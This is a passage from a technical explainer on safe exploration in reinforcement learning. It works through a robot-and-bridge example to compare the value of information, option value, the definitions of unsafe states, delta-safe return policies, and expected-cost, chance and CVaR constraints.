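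With the actual penalty of 1 point per test, a plan limited to one test has a value of 4.2. The value rises to 4.54 with at most two tests and to 5.22 with no limit. Much of the benefit of allowing more tests comes from being able to test again when two results conflict.

As with the locked door, information is worth gathering only if it can change what the robot does. A test that revealed the colour of the paint would be worth −1, however uncertain the robot was about the colour. Agents do not easily learn this distinction through training. In *Learning to Explore in POMDPs with Informational Rewards*, Xie, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2024) use the example of a driver who checks the traffic before choosing a route. An agent that learns by copying an expert who already knows the traffic will never see the expert check. Xie and colleagues therefore add a bonus for gathering information during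 training, but first filter out information that does not help with the task, such as the state of roads that do not lead to the destination.

### How the stakes change the stopping point

The robot's caution comes from the size of the loss rather than from a rule requiring caution, as the solutions for other losses show.

| Loss if the bridge is rotten | Best plan | Value | Crash probability, averaged over the prior | Crash probability if the bridge is rotten |
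|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cross at once | 7.00 | 20% | 100% |
| 10 | Cross at a lead of 1, give up at −2 | 6.31 | 2.2% | 11% |
| 100 | Cross at a lead of 2, give up at −2 | 5.22 | 0.24% | 1.22% |
| 1,000 | Cross at a lead of 3, give up at −2 | 4.19 | 0.027% | 0.14% |

In the last three rows, each tenfold increase in the loss from a crash cuts the crash probability by a factor of eight or nine, so the average loss from crashes rises only slightly, from 0.22 to 0.24 to 0.27 points. The agent weighs the loss from running more tests against the expected loss from a crash, so it never aims for a crash probability of zero.

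Only the crossing threshold changes between these three rows. In each, the robot gives up at a lead of −2, where a sound bridge is too unlikely to justify further tests. The size of the loss doesn't change this point because it doesn't affect the reward for crossing a sound bridge. If the loss exceeds about 20 million points, the robot should refuse without testing, because even the best plan with testing, which crosses at a lead of seven, then loses as many points to tests and remaining crash risk as it gains from sound bridges.

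### The value of keeping options open

Economists studied a similar problem in decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher argued that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its net benefit, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity. Claude Henry published a paper on irreversible investment the same year.

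Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in its simplest form. A planner has to decide whether to develop a piece of land now or leave it as it is until a second period. Development is permanent. Its future benefit depends on an unknown θ, which the planner learns at the start of the second period. Let B₁ be the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land. The two choices are worth

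Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Preserve for now: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

where E is the average over θ. A planner who expects to learn nothing would replace the last term with max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}, the better of the two averages. The difference between the two expressions is the option value:

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} ≥ 0

The value of the information from a test cannot be negative, because choosing after seeing the result is never worse on average than choosing before. This holds even if the planner is not risk-averse.

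Suppose the probability of rot is only 5%, and an inspector will announce the bridge's condition tomorrow at no charge. Crossing today is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so a robot that compares only average gains and losses would cross. Waiting earns no reward today but is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, because the robot will cross only if the bridge is sound. The option value is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. A reversible action can therefore be better than an irreversible one with a higher immediate reward.

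The OECD points out that the argument holds only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The robot gains nothing by waiting until tomorrow if the inspector never comes. If it could undo a bad crossing without any loss, it could cross today and find out.

Even then, waiting is not always best. Suppose the robot loses 6 points by waiting a day. The news is still worth 5 points to it if it waits, but waiting is now worth only 3.5, compared with 4.5 for crossing today. *Quasi-Option Value* (1987) uses Arrow and Fisher's original term for this option value. It says that claims that the value can be negative come from confusing the value of the information with the net benefit of preserving the land.

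The same example bears on a later dispute about the term "option value". Fisher holds that this option value is equivalent to the one in Dixit and Pindyck's theory of investment, which is the value of being allowed to postpone. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* rejects his proof. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that Fisher's is a value of learning for someone who preserves, while Dixit and Pindyck's is a net value. With a delay cost of 6, the information is worth 5 to a robot that waits, but permission to postpone is worth nothing because the robot would not use it. The two values therefore differ in this case, as the critics argue. The Bellman equation avoids the problem because it compares whole plans, including the cost of delay.

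### When better information means less caution

An agent that expects to learn more should sometimes, but not always, be more careful. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows when it should. Epstein calls one source of information more informative than another if every possible user would do at least as well with it as with the other.

For an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to cross, he proves that if waiting is the best choice with poor information, it remains the best choice with better information. Information that arrives after an irreversible action cannot change that action's value, because the agent has no decision left to make, while better information can only raise the value of waiting.

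The conclusion can fail when the agent chooses an amount. Epstein considers a person who divides her wealth among three periods of spending. Saving keeps her options open, because money she spends is gone. Her savings earn a known return at first and an uncertain return later, and she receives news about the second return before deciding how much to keep invested. More informative news gives her a reason to save more, to take advantage of it, but it also helps her make better use of whatever she saves, so she can afford to spend more now.

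Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly extra spending loses value to her. Epstein uses the utility function c^(1−α)/(1−α) for spending c, where a higher α makes her more reluctant to accept unequal spending. Better news raises her saving if α is below 1, has no effect if α is 1, and lowers it if α is above 1.

For example, let α be 2 and her wealth be 100. Suppose her savings keep their value in the first period, then either quadruple or shrink to a quarter in the second, with equal probability. If she won't learn the second return before her second decision, she saves 71.1 in the first period. If she knows she will, she saves 70.3. She saves slightly less, and so leaves herself fewer options, because she expects to learn more.

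Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, accept this as a genuine exception but consider it unusual. They used simulations to separate her dislike of risk from her reluctance to move spending between periods, and found that the second was responsible. They dispute another of Epstein's examples, in which a firm orders machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of better information about the price can raise or lower the order. Narain and colleagues reply that a small order leaves the firm a wider range of possible output if workers can easily replace machines, while a large order does so if they cannot.

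A robot rationing a battery could face the saver's problem if each extra unit of charge is worth less to it than the last. Adding a rule that makes it hold back more whenever it expects to learn more could then lower its return, and solving the Bellman equation does not require such a rule.

### Learning about a danger before meeting it

The tests at the bridge are useful because a single hidden variable governs both the test results and the outcome of crossing. Separate Dirichlet counts for tests and crossings would remove this connection, as they did between the metres of the platform's edge. An agent using them that puts the probability of collapse at 20% will still put it at 20% after a hundred "sound" results, because those results change only its prediction of the next test result, and only a crossing would change its estimate for crossing. Crossing remains worth −12 and every test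 loses a point, so the agent refuses to cross and runs no tests.

Suppose θ₁ governs what happens in a safe place and θ₂ governs what happens in a dangerous one. If the belief is a product b(θ₁)b(θ₂), evidence from the safe place changes only the first factor. The agent can learn about the dangerous place from the safe one only if θ₁ and θ₂ are correlated in its belief.

The correlation does not have to be perfect. Suppose the same builder made two bridges, and the robot assigns a probability of 75% to both being sound, 15% to both being rotten, and 10% to only one being rotten, split equally between them. Each bridge is then rotten with probability 20%, as before. If the robot sees someone else cross the first bridge safely, the probability that the second is rotten falls to 5/80, or 6.25%. Crossing the second bridge is now worth 3.1 points, and the robot learned this without taking any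 risk. If the first bridge collapses, the probability that the second is rotten rises to 75%. If the robot treated the bridges as independent, that probability would stay at 20% in both cases.

Moldovan and Abbeel consider such correlations usually necessary for safe exploration. In one of their simulations, a Mars rover can drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of at most 5 degrees, so it can easily enter a crater that it cannot leave. The rover has a belief about the height of each square. A square's height affects every move into and out of it, so by measuring that height from a distance, the rover learns about all of those moves at once. Before it drives into a crater, it can find out whether it could climb back out.

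The rover's cameras provide this evidence only because the model specifies how height affects movement. In their simpler grid world, squares have heights from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and an agent can climb only one level at a time. For one move, the way back is blocked at only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so the agent can calculate, before trying the route, that it has an 80% chance of being able to return.

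### When there is no safe test

Some tests are dangerous. If testing a rotten bridge makes it collapse with probability e, again at a loss of 100 points, a plan with a single test is worth 4.2 − 18e, which is above zero when e is below about 23%. The robot should accept some danger in a test if the result is useful enough.

People often reduce that danger by trying a smaller version of the same action. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot who lifts a helicopter just off the ground and sets it down again, staying low enough that it would land safely even if switched off. Such trials help only if the helicopter handles much the same higher up.

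In Arrow and Fisher's setting, the planner does not need to run tests, because information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. A robot that learns only by acting may have no safe source of information. If tests at the bridge were right only half the time, the robot would learn nothing from them, and its choice would again be between −12 and 0. It would never cross, like the robot that never left the inner lane, even though the bridge has an 80% chance of being sound.

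A longer planning horizon can reverse that decision. Suppose the robot gains 10 points on each of n crossings if the bridge is sound, while a rotten bridge collapses on the first crossing and loses it 100 points. The first crossing reveals which kind of bridge it is, so with a 20% chance that the bridge is rotten, trying it has an expected value of 8n − 20 points. For two crossings this is −4, so the robot refuses. For three it is 4, so the robot accepts the risk. For a thousand it is 7,980.

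The robot learns from its first crossing whether later crossings are safe, whereas the delivery robot in the crowd faced a new danger on every trip. A longer future therefore makes the first crossing more attractive, because the possible reward grows while the loss stays fixed at 100. A designer who considers a 20% chance of a crash unacceptable at any reward has to make the loss grow with the reward or limit the risk separately.

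## What counts as unsafe when the dynamics are unknown

A designer who wants to limit risk separately from reward has to decide which outcomes count as unsafe. Researchers have defined unsafe outcomes in four main ways: entering a state that someone has labelled unsafe, exceeding a budget of accumulated cost, losing the ability to return, and losing reward that later good behaviour cannot make up. The same action is often unsafe under one definition and safe under another, even when the agent knows the dynamics.

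### Labelled states

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, start from a set Φ of error states, such as collisions, in which the run ends. The risk of a policy π from a state s is

ρ^π(s) = Pr(the agent ever enters Φ | it starts in s and follows π)

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose risk is below a chosen limit ω.

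A simpler approach would be to give error states a large negative reward. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer then does not know how much risk the agent will take. At the bridge, a penalty of 100 points led to a crash probability of 0.24%, but the designer could find that number only by solving the whole problem. They also give the example of a chemical plant where the return measures yield. They think it inappropriate for the same number to reflect an explosion that affects human lives.

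Labels only help if someone knows in advance what to label, and even then the agent may not know which actions lead to a labelled state. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that methods that learn the risk from experience have to repeatedly visit error states, such as helicopter crashes and bankruptcies. It also describes a definition by Hans and colleagues, who call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold. This definition needs no separate labels, but it makes safety depend on the reward function again.

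### Cost budgets

In a constrained MDP, each action has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward. The agent maximizes its expected return subject to a limit ξ on expected total cost:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard treatment of its subject. Its publisher, Routledge, describes that subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays short while maximizing throughput.

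A limit on the probability of entering a state labelled unsafe is a special case of a limit on expected total cost. Geibel and Wysotzki assign an undiscounted cost of 1 when a run ends in an error state, so the expected total cost equals the risk. The two limits differ if the agent can stay in an unsafe state. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of spending ten steps in a hazardous area and otherwise never enters it. The expected number of hazardous steps is 0.1, so a limit of 0.05 on that number rules the policy out, while a 5% limit on the chance of ever entering the area allows it. The expected number of hazardous steps is never smaller than the chance of at least one, so limiting the expected number is a stricter substitute for limiting the chance of entry.

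The best policy under a budget may have to choose at random. Suppose the robot on the platform has one step to take, with a reward of 1 in the inner lane and 2 at the edge, where it has a 20% chance of slipping. If its overall chance of slipping is limited to 5%, the robot should take the edge with probability 1/4, for an average reward of 1.25. A penalty for slipping can't reliably produce this policy. The robot always takes the edge if the penalty is below 5 and never does if it is above 5. At exactly 5, every mixture of the two choices has the same average score, so the penalty doesn't favor the 1/4 mixture over the others.

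*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that this is a general problem with merging several objectives into one reward. It also acknowledges that random choices are hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving. When the dynamics are known and all objectives share a discount factor, solving a linear program quickly shows whether some policy meets the limits. If the designer forbids randomization, the same check becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

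A limit on expected cost also does little to constrain any single run. A policy that costs 0 in half of its runs and 2 in the other half meets an average budget of 1, but half of its runs exceed that budget. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989) compared limits on expected cost with limits on each run and found that they agree for some classes of MDP but lead to different policies in many others. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the agent to meet its limits with probability 1, even during training.

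*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations. They differ in whether a limit applies to each step or to the total, and in whether it applies to the average or to every run. The survey shows that two of the more general formulations can represent the others or give stricter substitutes for them. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cost limit can guarantee that the agent stays in a safe set with a given probability, but that limiting cost is not equivalent to requiring that probability.

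### Returning and recovering

Neither of these definitions requires the agent's actions to be reversible. An action is reversible if the agent can follow some policy back to its earlier state. Wachi and colleagues leave this requirement outside their framework and mention Moldovan and Abbeel's work as an example of it.

The reward-based definition asks instead whether the agent can still do as well as before. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use a condition called recoverability. Let V\*(hₜ) be the best value still available after a history hₜ of t steps, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let π\* be the optimal policy. An environment is recoverable if

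sup over π of | E^π\*[V\*(hₜ)] − E^π[V\*(hₜ)] | → 0 as t → ∞

If the agent acts as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the best policy, the condition requires that the gap between its prospects and those it would have had by following that policy from the start vanish as t grows. The agent does not have to return to any particular state. A trap violates this condition. Learning becomes even harder if losses have no upper bound.

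### Three cases

Three cases show how the definitions differ. In the first, a robot goes through a door that locks behind it, into a room where it can earn as much as before. In the second, a delivery robot knocks down a bystander and drives home undamaged. In the third, a garden robot draws water from a 1,000-litre tank that nobody refills. It earns 1 point on a day when it uses one litre and 1.5 points on a day when it uses two.

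| Definition of unsafe | One-way door | Injury, then return | Draining the tank at two litres a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled state | Safe, unless someone has labelled the new room | Unsafe only if the state records the injury and someone has labelled it | Unsafe once the water falls below a labelled level |
| Cost budget | Safe, if the door has no cost | Unsafe if injuries have a cost and the budget is small enough | Unsafe if the budget limits use over a long period |
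| No way to return | Unsafe | Safe, if the state is the robot's position | Safe if the state is the robot's position; unsafe from the first litre if it includes the water level |
| Unrecoverable loss of reward | Safe | Safe, if the injury does not affect later rewards | Depends on the discount factor |

The door is irreversible but not catastrophic. The injury is catastrophic, but it counts as reversible if the robot's model contains only the robot's own position, because the robot can return to where it was. A penalty of 100 points would not make the injury unrecoverable under Leike and colleagues' condition, because V\* includes only future rewards and the robot can still earn as much as before.

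The designer could add the bystander's condition to the state, so that returning means being at home with the bystander unhurt. Injuring the bystander would then be irreversible. But if the state also included the wear on the robot's tyres, every trip would be irreversible. What a requirement to return forbids therefore depends on which features of the world the designer wants restored.

No single day's use of the tank looks dangerous. A limit of two litres a day would never stop the robot, but a limit of 365 litres a year would. Without discounting, using two litres a day earns 750 points in total and using one litre a day earns 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the faster rate is worth about 15 points and the slower about 10, so the robot will use two litres a day until the tank is nearly empty. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns of this effect in environments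 that do not allow recovery, where even the best discounted policy can have regret that grows in proportion to time because it gives up later reward for earlier gains.

A designer may therefore need more than one definition of unsafe. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, simulated a Mars rover that had to avoid steep climbs and keep a safe route back. When the rover only had to avoid steep climbs, it soon got stuck. When it only had to keep a route back, it crossed the edge of a crater and then attempted an unsafe move. With both requirements, it explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the route-back-only rover, because its model treated the terrain as flat and every square as reachable.

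### Returning home with probability δ

Moldovan and Abbeel build their definition of safety on the ability to return, and apply it to an agent that is uncertain about the dynamics. The agent leaves a home state s₀ under an exploration policy π_o. At a random recall time T, for example when a helicopter runs low on fuel, it switches to a return policy π_r. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a single return policy for which

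Σ_θ b(θ) Σₛ Pr(S_T = s | θ, π_o) Pr(reach s₀ from s | θ, π_r) ≥ δ

The inner sum is the agent's chance of getting home if θ is true, taking into account where the agent might be when it is recalled. The outer sum averages this chance over the belief. If δ is 0.98, this average must be at least 98%.

Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three simpler definitions.

**A list of safe states and actions is not enough.** In their example, the first move from home leads to a trap with probability 20% and otherwise to a state B. One policy then moves around without further risk, so its safety level is 0.8. Another keeps repeating an action that has a 10% chance of leading to a trap each time, so it will eventually end in one. Both policies use the same first move and pass through B, so neither the move nor the state is safe or unsafe in itself. The number of repetitions also matters. An agent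 that uses the risky action once can still return with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, but after two uses the probability falls to about 65%. At a safety level of 0.7, an agent that may be recalled after these moves could use the action once but not twice, and a fixed list of permitted actions cannot express that limit.

The definition requires one return policy for all possible worlds, because a separate policy for each would only help an agent that knew which world it was in. Suppose the agent can leave B by either of two exits. Only the first exit leads home in one world, and only the second does in the other. If the two worlds are equally likely, the agent is certain that a way home exists but does not know which exit to take, so any single return policy has only a 50% chance of leading home.

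**The averaged model can make an unsafe plan look safe.** A gate on the way home may be either always open or always jammed, with equal probability. The agent then has a 50% chance of getting through, however often it pushes. In the averaged model, each push has an independent 50% chance of opening the gate, so an agent that pushes ten times gets through with probability 99.9%.

### Why the definition is hard to apply

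Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their proof uses 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "x or y or not z".

The proof turns each clause of a 3SAT formula into a stage on the route home, with three possible ways through, each open only if its part of the clause is true. The agent does not know the values of the variables and considers all combinations equally likely. It has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one combination satisfies every clause. A method that could always decide whether the agent has any chance of returning would therefore solve 3SAT.

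The problem is hard because one variable appears in several clauses, so the same hidden fact opens or closes several stages. If the ways through were independent, the agent could multiply their probabilities and easily find the best route. The correlation that makes safe exploration possible therefore also makes the exact calculation hard. Moldovan and Abbeel say in the 2011 workshop version of their paper that this hardness is natural given the connection to POMDPs, which are also NP-hard to solve.

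### A stricter condition that a computer can solve

Their solution replaces the belief with the averaged model after all, but adds a penalty wherever the possible worlds disagree. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

σ(s, a) = Σₛ′ E_b[ min(0, T_θ(s′|s, a) − P(s′|s, b, a)) ]

where E_b is the average over the belief and P is the predictive probability from the averaged model. If all worlds agree on the chances, σ is zero, however risky the action is. The penalty therefore applies to ignorance and not to chance. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that when the total reward in every world is between 0 and 1, as it is for a probability of return, the averaged model with this penalty never overstates a policy's value.

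The grid world from the previous section shows how it works. The agent had moved to a place from which the way back was open with probability 80%. If the way is blocked, a climb fails and leaves the agent where it was. Let v be the chance of return in the averaged model. Without the penalty, the agent can keep trying, so v = 0.8 + 0.2v, which gives v = 1. The penalty is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 for each attempt, and so

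v = −0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v

which gives v = 0.6. The true value is 0.8. This agrees with what they report for this example, where the method doubles the probability of failure and makes the move only if δ is 0.6 or less. If the way back had a 50% chance of being open, as with the gate, the same calculation would give zero. The method never counts an unsafe policy as safe, provided the belief is right, but it also rejects some safe ones.

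The algorithm first solves an ordinary MDP to find the return policy with the highest penalized chance of reaching home from each state. It then solves a constrained MDP, maximizing reward plus an exploration bonus while keeping the penalized chance of return at δ or above. The agent takes one step, updates its belief and plans again. As with other constrained MDPs, the solution usually includes random choices, and in the experiments these sometimes made the agent wander. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore had the agent take the safest of the proposed actions.

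Each time the agent replans, the algorithm sets its current position as the new home. Turchetta and colleagues note that the guarantee therefore applies to each planning step, not to the whole mission. If every step used its full 2% allowance independently, the chance of having avoided traps would fall below half after 35 steps. Most steps use much less, but a safety level of 0.98 does not mean the rover has a 98% chance of surviving the mission.

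### The grid-world and Mars experiments

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in simulation in 2012. In the grid world, they compared it with a version of R-MAX that received a larger bonus for moves revealing more unseen squares. The R-MAX agent went down into places it could not leave. The safe agent avoided moves with no known way back. It made one of these moves later, after it had seen enough of the map to know it could return. In randomly generated grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, the agent uncovered a larger share of the map with the safety constraint than without it.

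The Mars experiment used a real height map of a 2 km by 1 km area, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover took 15,000 steps. The experiment measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Average planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
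| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover without the penalty, constrained to 0.98 in the averaged model, did just as badly. This confirms that the averaged model can fail in practice as well as in a constructed example. With the constraint set to 1.0, safe exploration was impossible.

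These results show that exploring with a safety constraint can work better than using a method designed for environments without traps, but not which safety level is best. The rover at 0.70 learned almost five times as much as the one at 0.98, but entropy does not measure how likely each was to get stuck. The method was also slow for its time. Planning with the constraint took about three to seven times as long as without it, on a grid of only 5,000 squares, and Turchetta and colleagues later described the linear programs as demanding even for small problems.

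### What the POMDP adds

The exploration POMDP can represent all four definitions. Its state includes θ, so a designer can label a state such as "on the bridge, and the bridge is rotten" as unsafe. The agent cannot observe whether it is in that state, but it can assign a probability to it. The belief also determines a policy's expected cost, chance of return and expected loss of reward, and a designer can limit any of these.

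A return policy that depends on the agent's belief as well as its position can use what the agent learns on its way home. The return policy in Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm depends only on position. Suppose a sign at B shows which exit leads home. A policy based on position alone still has a 50% chance of choosing the right exit, while one that also uses belief lets the agent read the sign and always return.

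The POMDP does not determine which definition to use, and in their workshop paper Moldovan and Abbeel base the choice on the application. They suggest a requirement to return for a robot crawling through earthquake rubble, a minimum expected reward for a chemical plant that has to stay in production, and a set of safe states for a helicopter, whose limits experienced pilots can specify. The 2012 version also lets a designer combine several requirements.

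The choice of safety constraint can change whether a plan counts as safe, even when the belief and the dynamics stay the same. At the bridge, the best plan was to test until one result led the other by two. Its crash probability of 0.24% meets a limit of 1%. It also meets a budget of three tests on average, but it would break a strict limit of two tests in 18% of runs. If the bridge can only be crossed in one direction, the robot ends up on the far side or in a crash about 79% of the time, so its chance of returning is 21%. A requirement to return with probability 90% would keep the robot on the near side in at least 90% of runs, even though its belief is that four bridges in five are sound.

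## Safety limits averaged over the belief

A constrained MDP limits the expected total cost of a policy. In the exploration POMDP that expectation also depends on θ, which the agent does not know. The simplest solution is to average the cost over the prior, as the agent already does with the reward. If C(s, a) is the cost of an action and c is the limit, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

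maximise Σ_θ b₀(θ) E_θ^π[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to Σ_θ b₀(θ) E_θ^π[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ c

where E_θ^π is the average over chance events when θ is true and the agent follows π. Kim, Kim and Poupart (2012), in *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use this model, a constrained Bayes-adaptive MDP, to restrict what an agent does while it is still learning.

In the bridge example, the designer can remove the 100-point loss from the reward and give a crash a cost of 1 instead. The expected cost is then the crash probability, averaged over the prior. A safe crossing still earns 10 points, and a test still subtracts 1.

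| Plan | Average reward, not counting crashes | Average crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 8.00 | 20% |
| Cross at a lead of 1, give up at −2 | 6.53 | 2.2% |
| Cross at a lead of 2, give up at −2 | 5.46 | 0.24% |
| Cross at a lead of 3, give up at −2 | 4.46 | 0.027% |

With no limit, the robot would cross at once, because a crash no longer affects its reward. With a limit of 1%, its best strategy is to choose at random between two plans, crossing at a lead of 1 with probability 39% and waiting for a lead of 2 otherwise. This reaches the 1% limit exactly and earns about 5.9 points on average.

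### Keeping track of the remaining allowance

An agent under a cost limit can't choose its next action from its position and belief alone. It also needs to know how much of the limit is left. Kim and colleagues therefore add a third quantity to the state, the admissible cost d, which is the expected cost the agent may still incur. It starts at c, and after an action with cost C(s, a) it becomes

d′ = (d − C(s, a)) / γ

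Dividing by γ restates the remainder in the units of the next time step. The agent then plans over (s, b, d).

When an action can have several outcomes, the agent can allow a different expected cost after each, as long as the average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, equals the remainder. Suppose the robot at the bridge may test only once and its crash limit is 1%. There is no discounting and a test has no crash cost, so the remainder is still 1%. After a "rotten" result, which has probability 26%, the robot gives up and needs no allowance. It can move the whole allowance to the "sound" result, where it becomes 0.01/0.74, or 1.35%. The bridge is still rotten with probability 2.7% after a "sound" result, so the robot may cross half the time. With an allowance of 1% after both results, it could cross only 37% of the time.

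An earlier algorithm for constrained POMDPs divided the allowance among observations in proportion to their probability, which gives the second of these plans. Kim and colleagues instead find the best division by solving a small linear program at each step.

In one simulation, an agent collects flags in a maze of 33 cells without knowing how often its moves will fail. Every action uses one unit of battery, except staying at the charging station. The discount factor is 0.95, so an agent that never recharged would have a total discounted cost of 20, and a limit of 20 has no effect. With a limit of 18, one move lowers the admissible cost to 17.9, while one step at the charger raises it to 18.9. An agent that kept moving would reduce the admissible cost to zero in about 45 steps. The agent trained under this limit usually returned to the charger between the first and second flags, which the unconstrained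 agent had no reason to do.

In a second task, a chain of five states, they lowered the limit from 100 to 75, 50 and 25. The agent gave up reward to meet each limit, and its average cost matched the limit to within statistical error. In both tasks, the agent knew everything about the dynamics except one or two slip probabilities. They did not test the chain with completely unknown dynamics, where even the unconstrained algorithm had failed to learn a near-optimal policy. The costs were also mild, since an agent that exceeds its battery budget in these simulations keeps working. The results therefore show that the method can ration a resource, but not that it can prevent disasters.

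### A penalty or a separate limit

A designer could try to get the same behaviour by subtracting a penalty λ for every unit of cost, so that the agent maximizes R − λC. *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, by Lee, Jang and colleagues, shows how closely the two approaches are related. Once the problem is a linear program over beliefs, the limit has a multiplier λ\*, and

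best reward under the limit = max over π of { E[total R] − λ\* E[total C] } + λ\* c

The two sides are equal whenever the constrained problem has a solution. At the bridge with a limit of 1%, the multiplier is about 54.5 points. With that penalty, the best plans are worth 5.33 points, and adding back 54.5 × 0.01 gives the 5.9 points found above.

As in the choice between the inner lane and the edge, the right penalty does not guarantee the right mixture. At a penalty of 54.5 points, crossing at a lead of 1 has the same penalized value as crossing at a lead of 2, so the agent may always cross at a lead of 1, with a crash probability of 2.2%.

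The multiplier also depends on the prior, so a designer who wants a crash probability of at most 1% would have to solve the problem again for each prior. Suppose the penalty stays at 54.5. If the prior probability that the bridge is rotten is 10%, the robot crosses at a lead of 1 and crashes with probability 1.1%, which breaks the limit. If the prior is 50%, it waits for a lead of 2 before crossing, gives up at −1, and crashes with probability 0.55%.

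Lee and colleagues also prove that if some policy meets the limit with τ to spare, and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then the multiplier λ\* is at most R_max/(τ(1 − γ)). This bound goes to infinity as τ approaches zero. At the bridge, tightening the crash limit from 1% to 0.1% raises the multiplier from 54.5 to about 460.

Many algorithms adjust the penalty during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) does this for an agent that sees only camera images. It keeps reward and safety separate partly because a reward full of special cases can have side effects that appear only after deployment. The multiplier λ rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The designer doesn't have to guess λ, but the agent has to break the limit for a while before the penalty becomes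 large enough. The paper acknowledges that the agent could cause harm in any interaction before it reaches a safe policy.

### What the average hides

Suppose a bridge is rotten with probability 1%, and a rotten bridge always collapses. A robot that crosses without testing has an average crash probability of 1%, so it meets a 1% limit even though it is certain to crash if the bridge is rotten.

More generally, if only one world is dangerous and it has prior probability p, a limit of c lets the agent crash in that world with probability c/p, or with certainty if p is no larger than c. If the bridge has a 20% chance of being rotten, a 1% limit allows a 5% chance of crashing when it is rotten, and the robot's mixture of plans crashes that often. If the chance of rot is 2%, the same limit allows 50%, so the limit gives the least protection in the worlds that the designer considers least likely.

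A designer who trusts the prior and sends out one robot may not mind, because the overall chance of a crash is still 1%. The difference matters when the same mistake can happen many times. Suppose a thousand robots each cross a different bridge. If each bridge has its own independent 1% chance of collapsing, about ten robots will crash. If the bridges share a design that is faulty with probability 1%, either all the robots will crash or none will. The expected number of crashes is ten in both cases, so a limit on expected cost either allows both or rules out both.

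The small probabilities are also the hardest to justify. If the probability of the faulty design should have been 5% rather than 1%, a robot that relied on the 1% limit would take five times the intended risk while still meeting the limit under its model.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

Because a limit on expected cost does little to constrain any single run, a designer may prefer a chance constraint, which limits how often the total may exceed a threshold k:

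Pr( Σₜ C(sₜ, aₜ) > k ) ≤ δ

The probability in a chance constraint accounts for both the agent's uncertainty about θ and randomness within each world. Kim and colleagues mention such constraints, which they call percentile cost constraints, but use expected cost because it is easier to compute. A fixed penalty on each unit of cost cannot replace a chance constraint, because the next unit matters only if it takes the total past k. The agent therefore has to know how much cost it has accumulated.

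A chance constraint does not solve the problem of the rare bad world, since the robot that always crashes in a world of probability 1% still satisfies a 1% limit on the chance of a crash. The constraint also does not depend on how far the total exceeds the threshold, so an overrun of one unit counts the same as an overrun of a million.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does take the size of a loss into account. It is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a total return Z, let VaR_α(Z), the value at risk, be the smallest number z for which the probability of Z ≤ z is at least α. Then

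CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du

With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and a smaller α makes the agent more cautious. If the bridge is rotten with probability 1% and the reward again includes the 100-point loss for a crash, crossing at once is worth 8.9 points on average. The worst 10% of outcomes are the 1% in which the robot crashes and another 9% in which it earns 10 points, so their mean is (−1 + 0.9)/0.1 = −1. A robot that maximizes CVaR at a level of 10% would therefore refuse rather than cross at once. If a crash lost 1,000 points, the mean of the worst 10% would be −91.

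### Risk from ignorance and chance together

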